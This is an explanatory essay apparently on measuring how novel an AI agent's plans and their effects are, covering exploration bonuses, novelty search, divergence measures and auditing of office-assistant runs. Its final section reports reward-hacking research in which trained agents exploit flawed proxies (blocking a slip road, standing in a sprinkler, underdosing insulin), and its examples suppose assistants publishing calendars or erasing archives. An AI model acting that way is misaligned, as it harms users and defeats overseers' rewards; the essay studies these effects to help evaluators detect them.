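*Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the features that make two plans different. These features form the dimensions of a grid. Each plan falls into one box, and two plans in the same box count as the same behaviour however much their actions differ. The planner finds a plan, rules out its box and searches again. It needs only a simulator that returns the next state for each action, not a written model of the environment.

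The researchers express the features in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how things change over time. For example, the formula

$$\neg g_b \;\mathsf{U}\; g_a$$

means that part $b$ of the goal remains unachieved until part $a$ is achieved. In one puzzle game, they distinguished solutions by the order in which blocks disappeared and by the final score. For the first level, their planner found three kinds of solution, one with a score between 300 and 400 and two with scores between 200 and 300 that cleared the blocks in different orders.

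This notation can also describe temporary effects. $\Diamond\,\text{public}$ means that Priya's calendar is public at some point, and $\Diamond\Box\,\text{public}$ means that it becomes public and stays that way. A run in which the assistant shares the calendar for only ten minutes satisfies just the first formula, so a descriptor with both formulas would distinguish it from a run that never shares the calendar and from one that leaves it public. Checking the formulas requires an ordered log of writes, like the one described earlier for SABench.

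Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the planner on 1,358 problems and compared it with a simpler version that only avoided repeating an exact plan. There were 73 problems for which both versions found the ten plans requested. On these, the full planner covered an average of 7.4 boxes per problem and the simple version covered 2.7. An advantage was to be expected, because the researchers counted the same boxes that the full planner was designed to find. However, the full planner found ten plans for only 78 problems in total, compared with 179 for the simple version, and took an average of 8.2 minutes instead of 0.4.

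The notation handles numbers poorly because the planner needs a separate yes-or-no statement for every possible cost or score. For a novelty score, though, the main limitation is that users must name the features in advance. If nobody names programs left running as a feature, a plan that leaves one running is grouped with a plan that doesn't.

*Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents in its benchmark, MUTATE. An agent explores a text-based world with a fixed goal, such as dealing with a beehive. The designers worked out four different ways to solve each stage. For the beehive, these include putting on protective clothing to remove the nest, calming the bees with smoke from a burning newspaper, and phoning experts whose number is on a flyer. The agent gets four attempts, and the benchmark blocks any route it has already used successfully.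 Using a different tool doesn't count as a new route if the mechanism is the same.

The best of the eight models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 30 of the 56 routes across ten scenarios, while people found 44.75 on average. When a route failed, the models often replaced a tool but kept the same mechanism, which a score based on actions would have counted as variety.

A measure based on a fixed list of routes can't give credit for a route that isn't on the list. Park and colleagues therefore add another measure, in which a language model rates individual steps for originality, for detail and for how well the agent's reasoning justifies the action. It rates steps that didn't immediately succeed, so an unusual idea can score well even if it never works. The two measures can rank models differently. Qwen3-30B's steps were rated slightly more original on average than Claude Haiku 4.5's (2.595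 compared with 2.534), but Qwen found only 7 routes while Haiku found 25.

Neither measure directly compares effects. The list of routes classifies mechanisms, and the originality rating relies on the agent's written reasoning as well as its action. Two routes in the same category could leave the garden in different states, for example if one agent puts out the burning newspaper and the other sets fire to the lawn. An effects score could also use predefined categories, but they would have to be based on what changes in the environment, with an extra category for changes that fit nowhere else. A person would need to check the runs in that extra category, since they could contain new kinds of effect or errors in the record.

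### The ugly duckling theorem

We can't avoid these choices by including every possible feature and giving each the same weight, as the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s. His result is called the *ugly duckling theorem* because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The proof is short. Suppose there are $n$ distinct objects, and a property is anything that is either true or false of each one. There are then $2^n$ possible properties, one for each way of assigning "true" and "false" to the objects. Now take any two of the objects and count the properties that are true of both. The assignments for those two are fixed, and the other $n-2$ objects can have either value, so the number is

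$$2^{\,n-2}$$

This doesn't depend on which two objects were chosen. Every pair shares the same number of properties, so every pair is equally similar.

The three road plans illustrate the theorem. With $n = 3$ there are eight possible properties, and each pair of plans shares two of them. One is the trivial property that is true of all three plans. The other is different for each pair:

| Property | Direct | Detour | Other town |
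|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses exactly two roads | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is anything except the direct route through A | No | Yes | Yes |

Each of the remaining four properties is true of only one plan or of none. If all eight count equally, the detour is no closer to the direct plan than the route through B is. Most people would call the last property in the table artificial, but anyone who gives it less weight than "goes through A" is no longer treating all properties equally.

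Whether a property is simple depends on the language that describes it, so favouring simple properties, as compression distance roughly does, does not avoid the need to decide which properties matter. If a calendar program stored "anything except the direct route through A" as a single field, that property would have the shortest description of the three.

The theorem applies only when all logically possible properties count equally. It allows for some choices of features to suit a given purpose better than others, and the Wargus experiment is evidence that some predict consequences better. But the theorem does rule out a neutral default. If a designer doesn't set weights, the software's data format or the units of measurement will determine them.

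Even three simple features show how much the weights matter. Suppose the descriptor for Priya's assistant contains the number of events moved, people contacted and permissions changed:

| Run | Events moved | People contacted | Permissions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual run | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Emails six attendees | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Makes the calendar public | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, the run that sends emails is 6 away from the usual run, and the run that publishes the calendar is 1 away. If a permission change counts as much as contacting ten people, the distances are 6 and 10, so the calendar run is now farther away. If the descriptor records whether anyone was contacted, not how many people, equal weights give both runs a distance of 1.

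A common statistical remedy is to divide each feature by its usual variation in the reference set, so that rare kinds of change count for more. This is also a weighting, and it fails in the most important case, when no earlier run made that kind of change. If no earlier run changed a permission, for example, the usual variation is zero and the division is undefined. The designer then has to choose a minimum for the variation, and that choice determines how novel the first run that makes a calendar public appears.

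The people who will use the score should help choose the weights, because they may care about different effects. An auditor may care mainly about permissions and outside contacts, while someone looking for better ways to schedule meetings may care about how many other events had to move. Either could also include options that the plan created or removed, such as whether the assistant can still restore a deleted file. They should choose the features before seeing the results, then recalculate the ranking with other weights that their colleagues would consider reasonable. If a plan is novel under only one set of weights, anyone who reports the score should name that set and explain why they chose it.

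## Scoring how unfamiliar the resulting states are

Once a designer has chosen the features and their weights, each run's effects become a point in the outcome space, and a formula can compare that point with the reference set. Most of these formulas come from research on exploration, where researchers reward an agent in training for reaching unfamiliar states so that it doesn't keep repeating the first behaviour that works. Such a bonus only has to be right often enough to send the agent somewhere useful, because a bonus that is too high for a familiar state just wastes some of the agent's time. A novelty score needs to be more accurate, because an error of the same kind may lead someone to report a familiar plan as a discovery.

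### Counting visits

The simplest method is to count how often a state has occurred. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, start from an established bonus of this kind:

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}$$

Here $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $x$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is $\beta$ at the first visit, half of that at the fourth and a tenth at the hundredth. It shrinks with the square root of the count because the error in an estimated average shrinks at that rate as observations accumulate. To score a plan's effects, we could drop the action and let $N$ be the number of runs with the same effects.

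Counting works only if states repeat exactly, which they rarely do in a large environment. If the record of Priya's office includes every file and message, every run ends in a new state and so gets the highest score. With a coarser behaviour descriptor, different runs can produce the same result. Three yes-or-no features, for example, allow only eight possible results.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues wanted visit counts for video games, where almost every screen is new in some detail. They used a *density model*, a program that estimates the probability of each state from the states seen so far. A good density model gives a fairly high probability to a new screen that resembles many earlier ones.

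To turn probabilities into counts, they compare the model's estimate for state $x$ before and after it learns from one occurrence of $x$. Call these estimates $\rho$ and $\rho'$. If the model worked by counting, with $\hat N$ earlier occurrences of $x$ among $\hat n$ observations, they would be

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

Solving the two equations gives the *pseudo-count*:

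$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If one more occurrence hardly changes the estimate, the state must already be familiar, and the pseudo-count is high.

The result depends on which states the model treats as alike. Suppose Priya's assistant emailed the attendees in 50 of 500 earlier runs and changed a permission in 10, but never did both in the same run. A simple density model might multiply the two frequencies, giving the combination a probability of 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.002. After one run that does both, the estimate rises to 51/501 × 11/501, or about 0.002235. The pseudo-count is then about 8.5, although the combination had never occurred before that run. An auditor might care about this combination, since the assistant could be emailing people a link to a calendar it has just made public. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address where the generalisation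 comes from. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a later variant that builds the density model from chosen features, which requires the choices described in the previous section.

Pseudo-counts may rank states correctly without being close to the actual visit counts. In the game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and grew with later crossings, even though the cars were in different positions. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures and in a different ratio.

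Pseudo-counts can differ from real counts partly because of how fast the model learns. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory requires this speed to decay over time. In true counting, the $n$th observation has a weight of $1/n$. Bellemare and colleagues consider a model that gives it a weight of $n^{-2/3}$ instead. This model still arrives at the right probabilities, but it reacts too strongly to each new observation. After 1,000 observations, its pseudo-counts are only about a tenth of the real counts, so a familiar effect would look much rarer than it is.

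The best-known result is for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms. Points are so rare that most earlier agents averaged close to zero and never saw most of the rooms. Bellemare and colleagues added a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$ to the game's own rewards. Within 50 million frames, their agent consistently got through 15 rooms, and one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames. They also tested the bonus with a different learning method on 60 games, and the number of games in which the agent did not clearly beat random play fell from 15 to 10.

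These experiments measured rooms visited and points scored, so they show that pseudo-counts can steer an agent, but not that a state with a high bonus is new to anyone else. The bonus depended only on what the agent had seen before, and the game's designers and players already knew every room.

### Error against a fixed random network

*Random network distillation*, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids both counts and probabilities. It uses two neural networks. One, $\bar f$, has random weights that never change, so it turns each state into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. Developers train the other, $f$, to reproduce those lists for the states that have occurred so far. The score is the remaining error:

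$$\|f(x) - \bar f(x)\|^2$$

For familiar states the error is small, because $f$ has had practice on similar ones. For a very different state it is usually large.

*BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) applied the same idea to behaviour descriptors, which is closer to what a score for plans would need. It counts a behaviour as novel if the trained network's error exceeds a threshold. The computation doesn't slow down as the history grows, because the method keeps no archive of earlier runs. However, the trained network can also be accurate on behaviours that have never occurred, which makes them look familiar. Salehi and colleagues reduce this risk at the start by training the two networks to differ across the whole behaviour space.

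The lack of an archive is a drawback for audits. A reviewer who doubts a high score can't look up which earlier runs came closest, and the error doesn't show whether the unusual part was a permission or a room booking.

### Distance to the nearest earlier runs

Novelty search keeps an archive and measures distances directly. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, write the score of an individual $x$ as

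$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{dist}\big(\varphi(x), \varphi(v_i)\big)$$

where $\varphi$ gives the behaviour descriptor and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the $k$ individuals with the most similar descriptors. Researchers call this *sparseness*, because it is high where earlier behaviours are thinly spread. The reference set contains the archive and the current population.

In the standard demonstration, the deceptive maze, a small wheeled robot starts at the bottom left and has to reach a goal at the top left, but the corridors that lead most directly towards the goal are dead ends. Salehi and colleagues confirm the usual result that a search rewarding closeness to the goal gets stuck in the dead ends, while novelty search reaches the goal. Novelty search compares only final positions here, so stopping in a dead end no longer scores highly once many robots have stopped there,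 and the search moves on to other parts of the maze.

Doncieux and colleagues used a similar maze to study what happens later in the search. In each generation, their program created 200 new robots from a population of 100 and kept the 100 with the highest novelty scores, using $k = 15$. The program keeps selecting robots this way even after they have reached every part of the maze. The highest scores then go to robots that stop in slightly less crowded places, so the search keeps moving through areas it has already explored. A high rank therefore doesn't mean that anything new has happened. To measure how much of the maze a set of robots could reach, the researchers divided it into 2,500 cells and counted how many the robots reached, instead of using the novelty score.

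Sparseness also works less well with long descriptors. As the number of features grows, a point's distances to its nearest and farthest neighbours tend to become nearly equal, so it matters less which runs are nearest. Salehi and colleagues report that most descriptors in novelty search have fewer than eight dimensions, but a full state diff could have hundreds.

The score also depends on which runs the archive stores. Some versions of novelty search store only the most novel individuals. If an evaluator did this with office runs, the archive would hold only unusual runs, and an ordinary rescheduling run might have few close neighbours. Storing every run, or a random sample, avoids this.

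### The first time a combination of facts is true

Researchers in automated planning have a rule that needs no distances. It treats a state as a list of facts, such as "the calendar is public". Farrell and Ware (2016), in *Fast and Diverse Narrative Planning through Novelty Pruning*, take it from Iterated Width, a planning algorithm that Geffner and Lipovetzky published in 2012. The novelty of state $s$ is the size of the smallest set of facts $F$ that are all true in $s$ and were never all true together before:

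$$w(s) = \min\big\{\,|F| \;:\; F \subseteq s \text{ and } F \not\subseteq s' \text{ for every earlier state } s'\,\big\}$$

Lower values mean more novelty. If any fact is true for the first time, the value is 1. If every fact has been true before but some pair of facts has never been true together, the value is 2.

The algorithm discards a partial plan as soon as its current state scores above a chosen limit. With a limit of 1, it would reject the detour on Bryce's road network, because returning from the dead end to town A makes no new fact true. Farrell and Ware tested the rule on planners that write stories. One problem took their planner Glaive more than 40 minutes without the rule and 37 seconds with it. But the limit can also remove every solution. The search with a limit of 1 found nothing on a problem called Ark, because every solution includes a step that makes no new fact true.

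Farrell and Ware also expected the rule to produce more varied stories. They generated 100 solutions for each of seven problems with two search methods, which makes 14 comparisons. The rule increased diversity in six and reduced it in two. These results are weak support even for diversity, and they don't test whether people would find the stories new.

In planning, each state is compared with earlier states of the same plan, so any plan that moves the review to 2 pm makes "the review is at 2 pm" true for the first time. A score for plans would have to compare against the states in the reference set instead. The first public calendar would then have a value of 1. Emailing the attendees and changing a permission would have a value of 2 if each had happened before but never together. This combination had a pseudo-count of 8.5 in the earlier example.

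The rule becomes too sensitive when the list of facts is long. A state with 300 facts contains 44,850 pairs, so after only 500 runs, some pair will often be new by chance.

The formulas also differ in how many precedents make an effect familiar. Suppose the reference set contains 500 usual rescheduling runs and a few that also made the calendar public, and the designer's weights put these two kinds of run at a distance of 10. Another run that publishes the calendar would get these scores:

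| Earlier runs that published the calendar | $1/\sqrt{N}$, counting this run | Average distance, $k = 10$ | Smallest new combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 fact |
| 1 | 0.71 | 9 | None |
| 5 | 0.41 | 5 | None |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0 | None |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0 | None |

Someone who wants to know whether an effect has ever happened should use the last column, or sparseness with $k = 1$. With $k = 10$, an effect counts as somewhat novel until it has ten precedents.

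### The noisy-TV problem

If an agent exploring a maze earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict what it will see next, a television showing random images can trap it. The agent can stop in front of the screen and collect the bonus forever. This is called the *noisy-TV problem*. A bonus for states with few past visits has the same weakness, because the agent has never seen each new image before.

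Office software has its own version of the noisy-TV problem, because it generates random identifiers for new events and records log times to the millisecond. Under the planning rule, each new identifier counts as a fact that has never been true before, so every run that creates an event gets the maximum novelty score. Subtracting an inaction baseline doesn't help, because the identifier would not exist if the agent had done nothing.

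Researchers have several partial remedies. One is to reward *learning progress*, which Bellemare and colleagues define as the fall in prediction error after a new observation:

$$e_n - e_{n+1}$$

Watching more random images doesn't help the agent predict the next one, so in principle they add nothing to the score. Random network distillation removes another part of the problem because its target is a fixed function of the current state, so there is always a correct answer to learn, even when the next image is random. But a stream of images unlike any before can still produce large prediction errors.

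Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2017, which is to keep only features that help identify the agent's action. This excludes a television that the agent can't influence, but it fails if the agent holds the remote control. An assistant that creates an event has a similar problem, because its own action produces the event's random identifier.

Evaluators of finished plans have an option that an exploring agent usually lacks. They can repeat the plan in a sandbox from the same starting state and see what varies. Three repetitions of the copy-and-delete plan might leave these values:

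| Field | Repetition 1 | Repetition 2 | Repetition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New event: start | 14:00 | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| New event: identifier | q7x2 | m0fd | z91k |
| New event: created at | 09:12:04.118 | 09:12:31.702 | 09:13:02.455 |
| Attendee list | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The start time and the empty attendee list are stable, so they stay in the descriptor. The evaluator can discard the identifier and the creation time but still record that the plan created an event. The evaluator should repeat the recorded actions, not just the request, because the assistant might respond to the same request with a different plan.

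A few repetitions won't reveal all the noise. If a field randomly takes one of two equally likely values, five repetitions will all agree one time in 16. Discarding whatever varies can also hide a real effect. If a plan runs a script that deletes one file at random, the name of the missing file changes every time, so a simple filter would remove the deletion from the record. Replacing the name with a description such as "one file deleted" prevents this. Rare effects are harder to separate from noise. If a plan collides with the nightly backup and loses data in one run out of 20, ten repetitions have only a 40% chance of including such a run, and a filter might then treat the loss as noise. The evaluator should therefore give reviewers a list of everything the filter removed.

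### Why scores from two dates are not comparable

A novelty score is supposed to fall when others repeat the same plan, but sparseness also falls as the archive grows, because new runs fill the space around every point. If runs are spread evenly over a two-dimensional outcome space, quadrupling the archive cuts the distance to the nearest neighbours by about half. A plan that scored 5 in January might therefore score 2.5 in October, even if the space around it had become no more crowded relative to the rest of the archive. Differences between the original scores of a January plan and an October plan would partly reflect the growth of the archive.

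Scores can also rise again. Searching a large archive takes time, so researchers usually limit its size. If the limit is too low, the search forgets where it has been and returns to old behaviours as if they were new, which Salehi and colleagues call *cycling*. To detect this, they take the population of generation $i$ and calculate its average novelty $Q(i,j)$ with the scoring function of a later generation $j$. They then check that, on average over later generations,

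$$\eta(i) = \mathbb{E}_{j>i}\left[\frac{Q(i,j)}{Q(i,i)}\right] < 1$$

so that old behaviours have become less novel. An evaluator could run the same check on an office score by rescoring last year's plans. It would be especially useful for random network distillation, where further training can make the network worse at behaviours it learned long ago.

To compare plans from different dates, an evaluator should score all of them against one frozen reference set and leave each plan's own run out of it. The report should give the set's date. If the set grows, the evaluator needs to recalculate the old scores.

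### Exploration by language-model agents

Recent studies measure how well language-model agents explore, but none appears to have tested its measure as a score for the novelty of a plan's effects. Of these studies, *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) most directly separates actions from outcomes. It reports that making an agent's actions more random often produces different actions with the same result. In one phone task, the agent has to save a note as a .txt file, which requires opening a menu of file types. In sixteen ordinary samples, the model mostly tapped slightly different points on the same part of the screen. When it first wrote a short strategy, sampled with more randomness than the action, the taps spread across the dialogue box and some opened the menu.

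The researchers used this method in training, together with prompts to learn from earlier strategies. On a set of hard programming problems, the original model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best competing training method reached a success rate of 64%, and theirs reached 73%. They also compared their method with a version of random network distillation that calculated the error from the model's internal activations at the end of each action. This version rewarded unusual output rather than unusual outcomes, and it did worse than ordinary training without a novelty bonus.

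To check whether their agent explored more, Szot and colleagues counted distinct outcomes. Two programs had the same outcome if they failed the same set of tests, however different their code was. By this count, their method found more outcomes during training than the ordinary one. This simple behaviour descriptor is based on effects and could be combined with any of the formulas above. But it covers only what the tests check, so two programs that failed the same tests would count as the same even if one also deleted a file.

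Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measure coverage instead. For each environment, they list $M$ checkpoints that a competent explorer should find, such as locations, important objects and ways to use them. *Exploration Checkpoint Coverage* is the share that the agent reaches or observes:

$$\text{ECC}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[c_i \in \tau]$$

Agents had up to 100 steps to explore three text-based environments without a task. The researchers then gave each agent's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much its success rate on later tasks changed. The averages were:

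| Explorer | Coverage | Change in later success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Explorers with high coverage also produced useful notes, which is some evidence that the checkpoints matter. Among the weaker explorers, though, coverage didn't predict which notes did the least harm. Training on task success alone reduced coverage for both Qwen models.

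An agent that finds the same checkpoints as 500 earlier agents gets the same coverage as the first one did, so coverage doesn't measure novelty. Two agents with 50% coverage may also have found different halves of the checkpoints. An evaluator could adapt the measure by counting only checkpoints that no run in the reference set had reached. The adapted measure would still miss anything that isn't on the checkpoint list, and it would mostly record what an agent found rather than what it changed.

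Other researchers look for wasted steps. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, put agents on a partly hidden grid where they had to find and complete tasks in the right order. A step is an error if it takes the agent no closer to any unexplored cell or any task that is ready to complete. Since an agent could also wander back and forth between equally distant targets, the researchers add a *stale score*, which starts again whenever the agent makes progress:

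$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t$$

$c_t$ counts closed loops through known cells, and $e_t$ and $n_t$ count the third and later uses of the same path or cell. When there are several possible targets, a step that increases $S_t$ is also an error.

Across 13 models, exploration errors on a logarithmic scale accounted for almost 95% of the variation in success rates, while errors in using what the agent had already found accounted for less than 1%. The researchers point out that the task design explains part of this, because an agent can't finish without first finding the tasks. The measure only detects repetition within a single run, so an agent that takes an efficient route makes no errors, whether every earlier agent took that route or none did.

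Two more studies measure exploration through reward. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models did worse at every task and budget than simple programs that explored and then used what they had found. One model searching for the highest point on a hidden curve often settled near a local peak and used most of its remaining queries there. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) calculates how much reward a perfect decision-maker could have earned from what the agent had discovered. In one example, the agent falls 12 points short of the best possible total, and the method attributes 3 of these points to poor exploration and 9 to poor use of its discoveries. Finding that perfect decision-maker is impractical in many environments. Neither approach would detect a new effect that earns no reward, such as a public calendar.

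*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) comes closest to a novelty score in form. It gives the agent a reward at each step for how unfamiliar the current state is, given everything earlier in the same session:

$$r_t = \text{Novelty}(s_t, \mathcal{H}_{<t})$$

The reward comes from *code coverage*, a record of which parts of a program's code have run. This should reduce some of the noise described above, because creating a second event with a different random identifier normally runs the same code as creating the first. But a program may also use one piece of code for every change to a calendar's visibility. If the assistant had already shared one calendar with a colleague, publishing another to the whole web might run no new code.

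## Comparing a plan with what the base model would have done

The scores in the previous section compare a plan with stored runs. A developer who still has the base model can make a more direct comparison by checking how often that model would have had the same effects on the same task. This shows whether training or search has made a rare effect common.

The developer can compare either the two models' actions or the states that those actions lead to. Comparing actions takes less compute, because a language model assigns a probability to every action it writes. But small differences in actions can add up to a large difference in effects.

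### Actions, states and two measures of distance

A policy's *action distribution*, $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in state $s$. Its *occupancy measure* gives the share of time that it spends in each state and taking each action there:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Summing over the actions gives a state-only version, $\mu_\pi(s)$. If all runs have the same length, a plain average over the steps also works. With that average, if Priya's calendar is public for 4 of the 20 steps in a typical run, the states with a public calendar have a total occupancy of 0.2.

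Two common formulas measure how far one distribution, $P$, is from another, $Q$. The *KL divergence* takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome is under $P$, and averages it over the outcomes that $P$ produces:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The *chi-squared divergence* uses the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}-1\right)$$

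The KL and chi-squared divergences are both 0 for identical distributions and infinite if $P$ can produce something that $Q$ never does. The chi-squared divergence is far more sensitive to outcomes that are rare under $Q$. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 1% under $P$. If its probability under $Q$ falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, its contribution to the KL divergence doubles from 0.046 to 0.092, while its contribution to the chi-squared divergence rises from about 1 to about 100.

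With the base model as $Q$, the formulas detect behavior that the new policy shows but the base model rarely does. If the two distributions were swapped, the formulas would instead detect behavior that the new policy has dropped.

Both formulas compare policies. For a single plan with outcome $x$, the corresponding number is the *surprisal*, $-\ln P_{\text{base}}(x)$, which is higher for outcomes that the base model rarely produces.

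### A rare action over 200 steps

Suppose an assistant spends 200 steps tidying an office's shared mailbox, and at any step it could permanently erase the archive. The base model does this with probability 0.0001 per step, which rises to 0.01 after further training. The two policies are otherwise identical, including in what they do after the archive is erased.

At any single step the policies are hard to tell apart, since both leave the archive alone at least 99% of the time. Over the whole run, the chance of erasing it is $1-(1-p)^{200}$:

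| | Base model | After training | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erases the archive at a given step | 0.01% | 1% | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| Archive missing after 200 steps | 2% | 87% | 3.0 | 37 |

After training, the archive disappears in most runs, even though the average difference per step is only 0.036 nats. Someone who checked only that average might conclude that training had changed very little.

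The occupancy measure also shows the change. Averaged over the 200 steps, the archive is missing 57% of the time after training and 1% under the base model. These shares depend on when the archive disappears as well as whether it does. If an agent erased it at the last step of every run, the state in which it is missing would have almost no occupancy, even though the office would have lost it for good. Comparing end states is therefore better for permanent effects. The occupancy measure is more useful for temporary effects, such as a calendar that is public for ten minutes.

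### Adding up the differences over a run

The figure of 0.036 nats is misleading because it covers one step. The divergence between whole runs is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the runs of the new policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\pi(\tau)\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}(\tau)\big) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\right]$$

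Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened in the run before step $t$. The environment's responses add nothing to the sum because, given the same history and action, each response has the same probability under both policies. In the example, the trained assistant takes an average of 86.6 steps while the archive is intact, including the step that erases it. Each step contributes 0.0362 nats, for a total of about 3.1 nats.

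This total limits how much the effects can differ. If $f(\tau)$ describes the outcome of run $\tau$, the *data-processing inequality* states that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\pi(f(\tau))\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}(f(\tau))\big) \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\pi(\tau)\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}(\tau)\big)$$

Leaving out information can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. In the example, the divergence between end states is 3.0 nats, slightly below the total of 3.1, because the end states leave out when the assistant erased the archive.

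A large gap in effects therefore requires a large total gap in actions, but actions can differ greatly without changing the effects at all. Suppose that at each step the base model is equally likely to use either of two commands that do exactly the same thing, and the new policy always uses the first. Each step adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the gap in actions, so 200 steps add 139 nats even though the end states are identical. Text-based scores have the same problem with paraphrased sentences.

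The inequality is useful mainly when the total is small. *Pinsker's inequality* states that no outcome's probability can differ between the two policies by more than

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

so a total of 0.02 nats allows a difference of at most 10 percentage points. *TeamTR* (2026), a method for fine-tuning teams of language models, uses this inequality to limit how far a change in the models' actions can shift the states they visit. At 3.1 nats, the formula gives a limit above 100 points, which rules nothing out.

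Best-of-$n$ search selects one of $n$ draws, so it can't make any run more than $n$ times as likely. The total is therefore at most $\ln n$, or 6.9 nats for 1,000 draws. Within this limit, search can still raise the chance of a one-in-a-thousand plan to 63%, as in the earlier example.

The totals for trained agents may be far larger. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They measured how unlikely each action was under the base model by its negative log-probability, which averaged 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own. The two ranges overlapped substantially. They also took the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for everything written in a run. By the end of successful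 runs, this reached about 228 for the trained model and 26 for the base model.

The action figures and the run figures are not directly comparable because the run figures also include the model's written reasoning. The log ratio averaged over all of the trained model's runs would equal the total KL divergence, but the figure of 228 nats covers only successful runs. If the total is close to 228 nats, it is much too large to rule out any realistic effect. Some of the total may also come from differences in reasoning that changed nothing in the environment.

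### Penalties on actions and penalties on states

Research on *reward hacking* compares the two approaches in the most detail. Developers usually train an agent on a *proxy*, a reward that only approximates the *true reward* they care about. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking as optimising the proxy but earning less true reward than a base policy does. They looked for a penalty that would prevent this by keeping the agent close to the base policy.

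They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Let $\Delta$ be a policy's improvement over the base policy in true reward and $\tilde\Delta$ its improvement in the proxy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's, their main theorem is

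$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the divergence is 1. The square root is then 0.6, so the proxy must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement in the true reward. A rise of 0.7 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.125.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a very broad class of penalties on the action distribution can't give such a guarantee. Their counterexample resembles the erased archive. The base policy has a small chance at each step of leaving a state for good, and another policy has twice that chance. As the exit becomes rarer and later steps count for more, the average difference per step between their action distributions shrinks towards zero, but the other policy still spends about a third less time in the original state. This is compatible with the data-processing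 inequality because these penalties average the divergence over the steps instead of adding it up.

The researchers then trained agents in five environments where the proxy has a known flaw:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. The agent can raise it by stopping a car on a slip road, so that traffic on the motorway never has to make room.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdown rules.
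- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin over the patient's health.
- A chat model learns from a small reward model, and a larger reward model stands in for the true reward.
- In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler where every tomato appears watered.

The diabetes simulator shows how the two distances can diverge. One policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its action distribution was close to the base policy's. But the patient's glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

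The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds with chi-squared penalties. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

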